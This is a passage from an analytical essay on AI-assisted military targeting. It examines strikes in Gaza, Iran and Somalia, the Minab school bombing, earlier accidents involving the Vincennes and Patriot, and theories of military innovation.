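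Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members, so this change alone would have greatly lengthened the list. The military also attacked what it called "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings, which made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days. Its spokesman said the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". The air force's chief of staff confirmed that the force no longer fired a small warning shot at a roof before an attack "where there is an enemy". The subtitle of Abraham's later article included "a permissive policy for casualties" alongside the AI system.

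The casualties also suggest that more than speed had changed. According to UN data cited by +972 Magazine, at least 312 families had lost ten or more members by 11 November 2023, compared with 20 families in the whole 2014 war. That is about 16 times as many families, but the military had attacked only 2.4 to 2.8 times as many targets, so the number of such families per target rose roughly sixfold. Faster target production can't explain that rise by itself. Looser limits on civilian deaths would explain it, but so might displaced relatives crowding into one house, or more frequent misidentification.

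Rules and software are hard to separate, because a policy of bombing the homes of thousands of junior members requires finding those homes. A source who worked in the targeting centre said its staff "are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". An analyst judged this way has little reason to spend an hour checking whether a target is wrong.

A limit on civilian deaths also depends on an estimate of how many civilians are present, and in Gaza that estimate came partly from machines too. Human Rights Watch describes a live map that used data from over a million mobile phones to colour 620 blocks by how many residents had left. Officers told journalists that they used the map in deciding what they could do in each area and which weapons to use. But Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and a phone with a flat battery is hard to distinguish from one whose owner has left.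 An officer could therefore obey the limit and still bomb a full building in a block that the map showed as nearly empty.

### The scale of the Iran campaign

In Operation Epic Fury, US forces had roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and carried out about 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested those first 1,000 targets. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports the Trump administration's count of 11,000 targets struck by the 32nd day, which is consistent with the later total. Sources switch between targets suggested, targets struck and strikes, which differ because one target may need several strikes and staff may reject a suggestion.

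How much Maven contributed is less clear. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that it supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. For this figure it links to a Reuters report from 20 March, three weeks into the war, which can't have covered the whole campaign. "Supported" could also mean anything from discovering a target to displaying it on a map. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that people have built over decades. Staffs may have planned nearly every strike on Maven while the software found only some of the targets.

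Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in remarks included in Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”* that AI tools can cut work that took hours or days to seconds. He also said that people will always make the final decision to shoot.

Palantir's Sankar gave a more specific comparison. By his account, planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, while one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks for the Iran war. That would make the later planner more than 1,000 times as productive. So large a gap suggests that the two figures cover different work, such as researching targets from scratch in 2003 and assembling strikes from an existing list in 2026. If one person did plan 2,000 targets in two weeks of 12-hour days, each target got about five minutes. That may be enough time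 to match a weapon to a building, but not to find out who uses the building.

### The time budget

A day has 1,440 minutes, so a single reviewing chain that handled 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 1.44 minutes, or 86 seconds, for each. A reviewing chain here means the people who together take one target through checking and approval before they start on the next. With k chains working in parallel around the clock:

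minutes per target = 1.44 × k

| Parallel chains | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours |

The Pentagon has not published the number of chains, so the table can't show how long anyone spent, but it does show that the headline figure is compatible with either careless or careful review. If each target took one person half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which about 42 people could cover in a 12-hour shift. A large headquarters could find 42 people, but it would be harder to find 42 who know the area, the language and the law.

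Many of the first day's targets had also been through hours of human work before that day. Albergotti's sources say that US Central Command maintains its list of fixed targets over many years, that military lawyers scrutinise it, and that reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A file prepared early can go out of date, as happened with the school in Minab. The last review has to catch such changes, but a fast campaign puts that review under the most time pressure. Moving targets, such as missile launchers, get little preparation, so nearly all the work on them has to be done on the day of the strike.

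The average time per target can also mislead. A headquarters that averages 14 minutes might spend two minutes on most targets and two hours on a few beside hospitals. That would be sensible if staff could tell in advance which targets were doubtful, but a mislabelled building may look routine.

The BBC asked Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in Britain and Europe, about commanders who might, under time pressure, tell their staff to treat Maven's output as already approved. He replied that this was a question for Palantir's military customers, according to *ABD, İran savaşında yapay zekayı nasıl kullanıyor, teknolojiyi sunan şirket ne diyor?*, a Turkish version of the BBC's report. That is a fair answer about who decides, but Palantir sells the software whose speed creates the pressure. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London told the BBC that putting speed and scale first leaves too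 little time to verify targets properly. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics made a similar warning at a Washington hearing in September.

### How better identification could spare civilians

A simple formula helps to separate the effects of software from those of speed and rules:

civilian deaths = S × (m + a)

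*S* is the number of strikes. *m* is the average number of civilians each strike kills by mistake, because the staff misidentified the target or didn't know a family was there. *a* is the average number per strike whose deaths the commander foresaw and accepted. Faster targeting tends to raise *S*, better identification can reduce *m*, and commanders and governments set *a*.

The hope of reducing m is reasonable, because analysts can't watch all their video or recheck every old file, while software can check everything without the lapses that boredom causes in people. Albergotti argues that a closer comparison of satellite images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the Minab strike. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare the target list with services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. This check would use machine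 advice to stop strikes rather than to propose them. Because it draws on a source outside the military's own database, it also helps catch errors that the machine and its reviewer would otherwise share.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, says in an interview republished by techyes that many of its military operators wanted to save American lives and reduce harm to civilians. There is no reason to doubt their intentions, but those intentions aren't evidence that civilian harm fell. Software built to find targets also won't necessarily identify reasons not to strike them.

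Better detection can endanger people. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers going home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

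If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the people involved were wrong about who was in it. Without the alert, the vehicle might have driven on unnoticed. A detector that prevents errors of omission also gives staff more decisions to make in a hurry, and some of those decisions will be errors of commission.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article is the most direct attempt so far to compare civilian deaths with and without Maven. The Intercept published it on 18 November 2026 with Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Project Maven's computer vision reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had recorded alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises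 the figures, and the table adds deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. Deaths per strike would have had to fall by nearly 60% to keep the total at 25.

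The higher toll per strike is also weak evidence that strikes became less accurate. The comparison is between about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance roughly one time in four. The counts are minimums for alleged strikes, so a change in how well local people and reporters documented attacks could also affect them.

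Other things changed at around the same time. In 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The Intercept (2025) reported that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting rules, without linking the increase to Maven. Looser rules probably changed the type of target too, because a commander who no longer needs near certainty can attack people and vehicles that he would once have let go.

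Strikes surged in the spring of 2017, after the declaration but months before Maven arrived. Airwars could therefore make a sharper comparison between those months, which had the new rules but not Maven, and the months after December. The sample would be small, but the rules would be closer to constant.

Evidence from other countries also suggests that rules strongly affect civilian harm. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025. The investigation linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept. Night and early-morning strikes did the most harm, probably in part because families were at home. Changing the hour of attack could therefore raise or lower the toll even if the software and rules stayed the same.

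There are still reasons to suspect the early software. Manson reports that Maven's first models were less than 30% accurate at detecting objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the models had trained on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. Manson writes that the risks of getting things wrong there "weren't as high", and she seems to mean the risks to the programme.

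Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a useful answer to Palantir, whose spokesperson told him that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. But the data don't show that Maven increased harm either. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* is accurate about timing, but readers will easily take it as a claim about cause. Shabibi names the other factors and says that the Pentagon's secrecy makes AI's role almost impossible to establish. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of his article on Airwars' own site, notes that the number of strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

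### What a fair comparison would need

Campaign totals combine the effects of the software, the rules, the number of strikes and the kind of target. To isolate the software's effect, a researcher would need to know which strikes relied on machine advice and for what purpose, then compare them with similar strikes made under the same rules without it. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the share of strikes that harm civilians from one in seven to one in ten, the study would need roughly 900 strikes in each group, far more than Airwars recorded in Somalia.

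The Iran campaign was big enough to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, but if Maven really did support almost all of them, there are hardly any in the second group. The Pentagon could instead compare targets that software proposed with targets from the older lists. That would also be difficult, because the software's targets would more often be moving vehicles and the older ones buildings.

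Measuring error rates would avoid part of this difficulty. Investigators could examine a random sample of a few hundred strikes to estimate how often the staff misidentified the target, and how often the machine's advice and the reviewer were each wrong. They would need access to intelligence files and, where possible, to the sites. No armed force has published such a study of these campaigns.

The US military sometimes answers questions about whether AI was used in a particular strike. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error in a strike of 2 February 2024 that killed a civilian, a spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The wording leaves some doubt about whether investigators had a log of AI use to consult or had simply found no mention of AI. If the military keeps such logs, it could publish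 the number of strikes that used machine advice, and how many of those killed civilians, without naming any targets.

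## Accident inquiries from the Vincennes to the Minab school

An inquiry into a single failure can recover details that campaign totals leave out, such as what was on the screen, who read it and what their orders were. But investigators pick a case because it went wrong, so they can't tell how often the same arrangements worked. Witnesses also know the outcome by the time they testify. The shooting down of an airliner in 1988 and two allied jets in 2003, and the bombing of a school in 2026, all killed people nobody had meant to attack. In each case it helps to separate what the machine showed, what people believed and what their organisation had arranged.

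### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, thought he was shooting at an Iranian F-14 fighter.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers and missiles. Aegis recorded its data on tape, so the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the tapes with what the crew had reported to one another.

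| | On the Aegis tapes | Reported by crew members |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, to about 12,000 feet | Descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Faster, and increasing |
| Transponder reply | Mode III only | Mode II as well, with a code linked to F-14s |

An aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Fogarty's explanation for the Mode II report is that the sailor responsible for identification had set his equipment to query the area around Bandar Abbas and didn't move the setting as the airliner flew away. The equipment did not track the aircraft automatically. The sailor probably picked up a Mode II reply from a military aircraft at the airport, which fighters and airliners shared, and attributed it to the airliner.

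The reported descent is harder to explain, because the altitude on the tapes never fell. Fogarty blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once crew members had heard "F-14", they unconsciously distorted what they read to fit an attack. Later analysts have suggested that the crew confused two aircraft because a track number was reused. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match the number another ship was using, and 4474 passed to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received data on that aircraft instead of the airliner. If that happened, the design of the system contributed more to the error than the inquiry acknowledged.

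The inquiry does not support the claim, often made in accounts of the disaster, that Aegis had identified an airliner and the crew ignored it. Aegis measured position, speed and height, but it could not determine the type of aircraft, and its display did not show size. A climbing aircraft with a Mode III code could have been a fighter. Fogarty reached the narrower conclusion that the system worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

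P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) gives the opposite account, in which the crew deferred to a computer that had labelled the aircraft a fighter. The inquiry gives little support to that account either, because the F-14 identification began with a sailor's reading of a signal.

The failure was therefore closer to neglect of reliable data than to automation bias, but Rogers did not knowingly reject that data. The large displays in front of him did not show the aircraft's altitude, so he heard it from people calling out across a noisy room while the ship manoeuvred hard to bring a gun to bear. A senior officer who relies on staff to read the machine, like a general who reads a one-page brief, can get a wrong answer even when the system is working correctly.

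The organisation had also made it easy to believe that Flight 655 was an F-14. Rogers had intelligence that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. A year earlier, 37 sailors had died on USS Stark when it failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft. Flight 655 left 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match with the timetable. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, but the ship sent several of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, found that American warships in the Gulf could not listen to civil air traffic control, except on the emergency channel.

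Someone called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged it. He decided to fire less than four minutes after he first regarded the aircraft as a threat. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was no threat. This suggests that the data allowed a better judgment, though Sides, unlike the Vincennes, was not in a gunfight.

The Pentagon released an edited version of Fogarty's report 47 days after the attack. It was candid about the crew's mistakes but left out the embarrassing fact that Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time, acknowledged this only in 1992. A service's inquiry into itself can therefore be reliable about the data on a screen but much less reliable about why the ship was there.

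### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main long-range air defence system, and its most important task during the invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. An American F-16 pilot later fired at a Patriot radar that was tracking him, damaging it but killing nobody. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system had indicated a ballistic missile.

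The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in January 2005. It credited Patriot with eight confirmed successes and one probable success in nine engagements with ballistic missiles, but found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly. Training exercises had revealed this weakness many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

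The board also criticized how the Army had organized the work. Patriot units lacked a good shared picture of the aircraft around them. The operating method was largely automatic, and operators were "trained to trust the system's software". That made sense for heavy missile attacks, when a crew has no time to consider each track carefully. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties for every missile.

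A ratio like that makes even very accurate software unreliable. If the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alarms would concern friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles during the same number of sorties, false alarms would have made up less than half of 1%. Trusting the same software could therefore be deadly in a war where enemy missiles are rare compared with friendly sorties, even if it was sensible in a war where they were common.

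The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had little access to the wider air picture because their battery's communications equipment had not arrived. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad because they covered weapons from around the world, though the crew needed only those that Iraq might have. Training had concentrated on recognising threats and had given too little attention to spotting false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

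It is hard to say that this crew showed automation bias. They relied on the software more than its accuracy warranted, but it showed a missile heading for their radar, and they had almost nothing else to go on in that minute. Most of the fault lies with the organisation that deployed them where many friendly aircraft were flying, with overly broad criteria and no independent source to check the software against.

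The F/A-18 case shows how a precaution can fail when people misunderstand the machine. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot units had responded to the Tornado's loss by keeping their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to act before anything fired. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

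*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can detect, track and engage targets with little human input. Army crews tended to let Patriot run and step in to stop it. Navy captains tended to decide beforehand how much Aegis could do alone, and officers normally took the decision to fire. The researchers conclude that an organisation's habits can protect it against automation bias or encourage it.

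The comparison is useful because the services used roughly the same type of technology, but it rests on very few accidents. The services also faced different threats, and a ballistic missile leaves less time for human judgement than most things that approach a ship. Navy habits would probably have given the Tornado a better chance. But people were firmly in control during the worst accident involving Aegis, the shooting down of Flight 655, and a crew that relied more on its computer's data might not have fired.

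### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds, but in July an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still listed the number of munitions as an unanswered question.

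There is strong evidence that the United States fired the missiles that hit the Minab school. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. By March, a preliminary American inquiry had also concluded that the United States was behind the strike, according to two unnamed officials in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) also reported that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but later reporting contradicts this. As late as 14 July, President Trump told an interviewer that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

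Anyone with commercial satellite images can check most of the site's history. In 2013 the school building stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base and it had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school operated openly, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

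### Inside the targeting process

Nearly everything known about how the US military handled the site comes from anonymous sources. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg report, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who describe an accumulation of smaller mistakes rather than one catastrophic decision.

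The oldest of these mistakes was that the military's main intelligence database still classified the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. At least one analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 and noted them, but in a system not connected to the database that informs targeting. CNN's sources, cited by The New Arab, say that a separate surveillance tool detected the changes and that its findings never reached the database. This could be the same episode or a similar one.

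In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had to finalise its targets quickly. The Guard's naval division was high on its list. Staff entered the Minab site, still under its old classification, into Maven along with other possible targets, and Maven's recommendations for the first day included it. Such lists took staff hours to prepare in past conflicts, but people involved in the review told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

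Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. If the officials are right, these staff made an error of omission, because they took the lack of an alert to mean that the file was sound.

CNN's three unnamed sources say the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts for users to verify old intelligence again, and that senior officers bypassed repeated warnings for "expediency". This complicates the account that staff were waiting for the system to warn them.

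Both accounts can still be true. The New Arab does not name the platform, so the alerts may have appeared in a program that fed Maven and no longer been visible once the targets moved on. Or some people may have waived the warnings, and others later saw a file without them and trusted it. The remedy depends heavily on which happened. Staff who wait for an alert they will never receive need to learn what the software can do. Officers who switch off a correct alert already know, and better software won't change their priorities.

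The last missed opportunity was a human check by Centcom's civilian harm mitigation team, whose members map civilian life around a target, estimate how many noncombatants are present and propose less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration had built up such teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them, and people with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Centcom's team went from ten people to one. The team's reviews were not compulsory but had become routine, yet nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site.

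Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026) reports that an impeachment resolution against Hegseth also accuses him of removing more than 90% of civilian harm staff assigned to combatant commands. The resolution has a named sponsor, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie, but it may rely on the same press reports, so it may not be independent confirmation.

### Five accounts of who was to blame

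| Who is speaking | Where the account places the fault |
|---|---|
| Unnamed officials in the Pentagon's inquiry, to Bloomberg | Old intelligence, rushed planning, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI |
| Three unnamed sources, to CNN | Senior officers who bypassed warnings about old data |
| Unnamed former officials and people familiar with the campaign, to Semafor in March | Human analysts who missed changes in images and public information |
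| Palantir's spokesperson | Not the software, and the company isn't responsible for the underlying data |
| The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran | The United States, for failing to do everything feasible to verify the target |

Albergotti's sources in the Semafor article, headlined "Humans — not AI — are to blame", explain how a school stayed on a target list for years, while Bloomberg's officials explain why nobody removed it in the last days. Despite the headline, both accounts can be true, because people can create a bad record and then rely too heavily on software to catch it.

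Where the accounts conflict, Bloomberg's officials deserve more weight because they had seen the evidence from the investigation. Albergotti published on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike, and his sources largely described how Centcom normally works. They said, for example, that a reviewer who noticed something odd would commonly ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but they did not know whether anyone had done so in this case. Bloomberg's officials did choose what to disclose, however, and it is impossible to tell whether some wanted to shift blame towards Hegseth's cuts or Palantir's product.

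Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts also said that the government is responsible for the data. They added that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven for re-checking the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that the earlier version did this poorly or not at all.

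The UN mission applied the legal requirement that an attacker do everything feasible to verify a target. The mission found that the American failure "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another, in Lamerd, amounted to the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report isn't binding. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

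The legal finding doesn't depend on whether Maven contributed. If staff could feasibly have compared two satellite images, believing that a program would do it for them doesn't obviously excuse them. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, so the finding supports further investigation more than it establishes anyone's guilt.

### Would the strike have happened anyway?

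The officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed several causes without ranking them. One way to compare the causes is to ask, for each one, whether the missiles would still have hit the school if that cause alone had been absent. The answers are judgements, and their reliability depends on the unnamed sources who supplied most of the facts.

Correcting the classification would almost certainly have prevented the strike on the school. Military experts cited by Albergotti say that a target identified as a school would have been removed from the target list. Centcom might still have attacked the base next door, and blast or a stray missile could have reached the school, but nobody would have aimed at it. It is less clear whether correcting any of the other causes would have prevented the strike.

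Connecting the 2019 note to the targeting database would probably have prevented the accident too, but that depends on what the analyst wrote about the site, which Bloomberg describes as remarks about modifications. If the analyst had written "school, in use", the note would have stopped the process at once, but "new wall and entrance" might have gone unread or been taken for ordinary work on a military base. The note's value also depended on someone having the duty to act on it.

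Obeying the alerts about old intelligence would probably have worked, because even a quick look at a recent image would have shown the play markings. The danger of ignoring the alerts depends on how many files had one. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 first-day targets did, and each of those files had a 1% chance of being badly wrong. An officer who waived a single warning would be right 99 times in 100. Waiving all 400 would leave about four bad targets on average, and a 98% chance of at least one. The senior officers who reportedly chose expediency were making policy, and waiving warnings can be reckless as a policy even if it looks reasonable for each file.

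The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the attack began. Planners could have postponed strikes on the targets they had not verified. Waiting a few days would have sacrificed some surprise, but fixed buildings could still have been hit later. A commander who believed that Iran's navy would put to sea within hours could reasonably have objected to waiting, but that argument applies much more to ships and crews than to every building on a base.

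As with the Belgrade embassy, extra planning time would have prevented the strike only if someone had used it to check a different source, such as a new photograph or an internet search. The task cut from hours to minutes was preparing target lists, which Bloomberg describes as including an assessment of how each target served the operation's objectives. Staff could have spent hours on that work without asking whether the building was still a barracks.

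If staff had known that Maven would not flag stale data, some would have checked the file themselves, and others would have assumed that an earlier reviewer had done so. People made that assumption long before Maven, which is the main weakness in the case for blaming the software. Still, falsely believing that a machine checks the data is worse than having no machine, because people then see no reason to check it themselves. If this belief was common at Centcom, correcting it would have made mistakes less likely on every target, though nobody can say it would have saved this school.

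The effect of cutting the civilian harm team is difficult to judge because Centcom decided at the same time not to involve the team in planning. A team of ten would not have seen the Minab file if it had been left out of planning. Involving only one person would hardly have been better, because if a review took an hour, one person working 12-hour days would need about 83 days to cover 1,000 targets. Ten people would need just over eight days. The school would have had a real chance of being reviewed in time only if the full team had been involved early, or if a rule had sent the riskiest sites to the team first.

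The officials Bloomberg cited say it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the site. There is some reason to think it would have. The team's job was to look for civilians, which meant using information other than the target file, so its review was the check least likely to repeat the database's mistake. Staff mapping civilian life around a base in a town would have had to be careless to miss a school with a public listing.

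Removing Maven probably would not have saved the school. The incorrect record was years old, and the Guard's naval sites were such a high priority that they would likely have been on even a much shorter list drawn up by hand. A slower campaign might have reached Minab on the third day, after someone had rechecked the target, or might still have bombed it on the first. Maven more plausibly contributed by increasing the number of targets. It helped Centcom attack more than 1,000 sites in a day, and a force that acts on more old files at once will make more mistaken strikes because of errors in them.

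Over-reliance on AI therefore matters in the Minab case as a missed chance to catch the error, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headlines suggest. The only evidence is what unnamed officials have told one news organisation about some staff's expectations. The evidence that the record was out of date is much stronger, because anyone can see the school in the pictures.

### The unpublished report

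The Pentagon's full report could settle several of these questions, particularly who bypassed the alerts and what the 2019 note contained. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a Jerusalem Post article citing CNN, says the investigation began in March under a general from outside Centcom, who submitted findings to Centcom in April. A Defense Department official said the later delay was due to the need to examine layers of mistakes that went back years. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months.

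In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Its sources were again unnamed, and the Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. Wattan News Agency's *أسرار حرب إيران.. ماذا يخفي البنتاغون عن العالم؟*, an Arabic summary of an article in The Atlantic, reported that Centcom's report was still unpublished in late November, after the elections. No release had come to light by 4 December, about nine months after the strike, compared with less than seven weeks for the Vincennes report.

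Congress has tried to use the annual defence bill to obtain information about the school bombing from the Pentagon. Stassis (2026), in *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, describes a Senate provision that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the department releases certain information. A House provision would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon can avoid this deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished. According to the Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the two chambers had not agreed on a bill by 17 November. Democrats, who will control both from January, have promised closer oversight of the Pentagon.

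Secrecy has also kept the findings from people inside the military. Analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all available intelligence. One of CNN's sources said this review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a leaked assessment by the agency undercut Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the agency's director lost his job. The agency would also have had to examine its own work, since people briefed on the inquiry say it supplied the outdated data for Minab.

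CNN's sources say Centcom "locked down" what investigators learned from the service members involved and let only a few officers see it. American forces were still striking Iran at the time, and their commanders were choosing targets from the same kind of files without access to what investigators had learned about how one such file led to a strike on a school.

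## How new technology has shocked armed forces before

Secrecy is one reason armed forces learn slowly, but many have failed to adapt even when any officer could have found the relevant facts. Political scientists have several explanations for this, based mostly on cases involving tanks, aircraft and missiles. Software that changes how a staff works is a different kind of invention, so applying these explanations to it is an extrapolation.

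### Theories of military innovation

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen argued that armed forces seldom reform themselves, because officers build careers on one way of fighting and large organisations rely on routine. Change tends to come when a defeat or a growing threat alarms civilian leaders, who then overrule the generals. In one of his main cases, British air defence, the Royal Air Force of the 1930s favoured bombers, but ministers who feared Germany made it spend more on fighters, and the fighters won the Battle of Britain in 1940.

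Maven fits this theory fairly well, since it began with a deputy secretary's concern about rivals. If Posen is right, civilians who fear a rival will get the military to buy staff software quickly, but will find it harder to change how analysts check targets, which they can't see from Washington. Civilian pressure can also make a force worse at using software, and may have done so when Hegseth cut the civilian harm teams.

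In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen disagreed with Posen, arguing that civilians rarely know enough to redesign how a service fights and that dissident officers lack the standing to persuade their colleagues. In his account, peacetime innovation succeeds when respected senior officers open a new promotion path, so that younger officers who practise the new method can rise to command. This takes about a generation. If he is right, headquarters will adapt properly to machine advice only when officers who understand the software, including how it fails, can expect to command brigades and divisions. Scarlet Dragon had a powerful patron in General Kurilla, but generals soon move to other posts.

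In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, who later helped run the aircraft-recognition experiments, examined who adopts a military innovation once somebody has shown that it works. He argues that adoption depends on how much money the innovation costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, so few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs very little, but many older militant groups with settled methods never took it up.

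Staff software is cheap to copy compared with a warship, and much of it comes from commercial firms, so rivals and small states should get it soon. But it changes who prepares and checks decisions and how many people a headquarters needs. Horowitz's theory therefore predicts that access will spread faster than benefits, because a rich force can buy accounts for 100,000 people without changing its procedures.

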